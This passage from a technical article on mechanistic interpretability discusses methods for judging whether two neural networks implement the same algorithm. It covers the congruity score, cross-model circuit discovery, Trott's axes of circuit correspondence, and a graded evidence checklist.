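Pairs of networks with the same program had high scores. The average was 0.43 for pairs with different sorting programs and 0.01 for pairs with one sorting and one non-sorting program. The score therefore also reflected partial agreement, since the four sorting programs are one algorithm when described as "sort, then check" but four when described in more detail.

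For indirect object identification (IOI), Sun and Toneva made ten variants each of several GPT-2 and Pythia models by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the known circuit with outputs from a sentence in which the two names were swapped. Scores were high within each family but averaged only 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia.

The grouping by family is consistent with each family having its own algorithm, but other differences between the families could also produce it. A model's activations contain everything it represents about a sentence, and only part of that helps it choose a name. Two families with different training data could therefore have dissimilar activations even if they chose the name by the same steps. The grouping also doesn't match the clearest known difference in the circuits, since GPT-2 medium lowers the repeated name's logit, as Pythia does, but GPT-2 small does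 not. The permutation networks mostly avoid the problem of unrelated information in the activations because they learned only one task.

### What the score depends on

Congruity depends on linear similarity, so it can miss a shared algorithm if one network stores its quantities non-linearly. Sun and Toneva give bounds that show what the similarity of activations can establish. In simplified notation,

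(*r* − *e*)/(*L* + 1) ≤ *d* ≤ *κ*₁ + *κ*₂ + *r* + *e*′

Here *d* is the distance between the two sets of implementations, *r* is the distance between the networks' activations, and *κ*₁ and *κ*₂ measure how widely the implementations within each set vary. *L* limits how much a small change in a circuit can change the activations, and *e* and *e*′ are approximation errors. If *r* is large and the errors are small, the interpretations must differ. But if *r* is small, *κ*₁ and *κ*₂ must also be small to show that the interpretations are close. They are unlikely to be small for an abstract algorithm that many different networks can implement.

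The method also requires researchers to know which components don't matter. Sun and Toneva point out that this is easier than finding a complete circuit, since researchers only need to score components one by one. But the results of such searches vary with the prompts and settings, and a mistake can raise or lower the score. If the changes are too small, each variant is almost a copy of its original, and even two networks with the same algorithm will score near 0. If the changes disturb components that do matter, the variants differ widely, and the score can rise for networks with different algorithms.

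The formula can also give a perfect score to two networks that run different algorithms. This can happen when the first network's variants stay close to it while the second network's scatter widely. The first network may then always be closer to its own variant and the second never, which makes *m* exactly 1 and the score 1. Reporting the two counts separately would reveal this imbalance.

Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the choice of changes also sets the level of detail at which the method compares algorithms. The researcher no longer has to write down an algorithm, but still has to decide which differences between networks to ignore.

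### Shared features and other kinds of correspondence

Another way to avoid naming an algorithm is to search for one circuit in two models at once. Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues did this for pairs of large image classifiers in *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (2026). Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues had earlier learned one dictionary of features for several models in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The new method also covers how features in different layers connect, so it can compare circuits.

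For each pair of models, a few hundred shared features were enough to reach 89 to 98 percent of the full circuits' accuracy in both. Hundreds of other features were available to both models but belonged to only one model's circuit. The researchers also transferred a class from one model to another without further training the second. This is stronger evidence than the accuracy figures because the second model had to use the transferred parts. But a method that trains one dictionary for both models is likely to favour features they share. Shared features also don't by themselves show that the models combine them in the same steps.

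Sean Trott, a cognitive scientist, argues that researchers should specify the respect in which two circuits are supposed to match. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* proposes five axes:

| Axis | Two components correspond if they |
|---|---|
| Function | do the same job |
| Position | lie in the same layer or at a similar depth |
| Development | form at a similar point in training |
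| Relations | interact with other components in the same way |
| Configuration | occupy similar regions of weight or activation space |

In Trott's results for Pythia, the development curves of previous-token heads had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model size and 0.95 between model sizes, even though the heads' positions varied.

Trott thinks function is probably the only strictly necessary axis, and that agreement on the others adds confidence. The study measured attention patterns but did not test what the heads contribute to predictions. Relations also matter for comparing algorithms, because the two kinds of induction head have the same function but use different information from earlier heads.

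### A graded checklist

Similar behaviour on ordinary inputs is only the starting point for a comparison. Once researchers have chosen a level of description, they can check four further kinds of agreement:

1. **Same intermediate quantities.** Simple probes can show that both networks contain the same quantities, but not that either network uses them. Networks with circular number embeddings could be using the Clock, the Pizza or something else.

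2. **Same steps.** Tracing the connections can show that both networks compute these quantities from one another in the same order. This separates the two kinds of induction head, and it exposed the weak point in the matrix account of group multiplication. It doesn't show that the traced path produces the answer, because a parallel path may do most of the work.

3. **Same response to interventions.** If swapping a quantity changes both networks' answers as the algorithm predicts, the quantity probably has the same causal role in both. The evidence is much stronger if the map is linear, works on new kinds of input, and picks out activations that the networks need for the task. Even perfect agreement can't separate algorithms that make the same predictions for every swap tested.

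4. **Same failures on unusual inputs.** Algorithms that agree on ordinary inputs may fail differently elsewhere, as the single-stage and two-stage sorting networks do on long lists. A consistent difference in failures is good evidence of a difference in computation, though it may come from how precisely two networks carry out the same steps. Matching failures are weaker evidence, because two algorithms can fail on the same input for different reasons, such as a token that neither network met in training.
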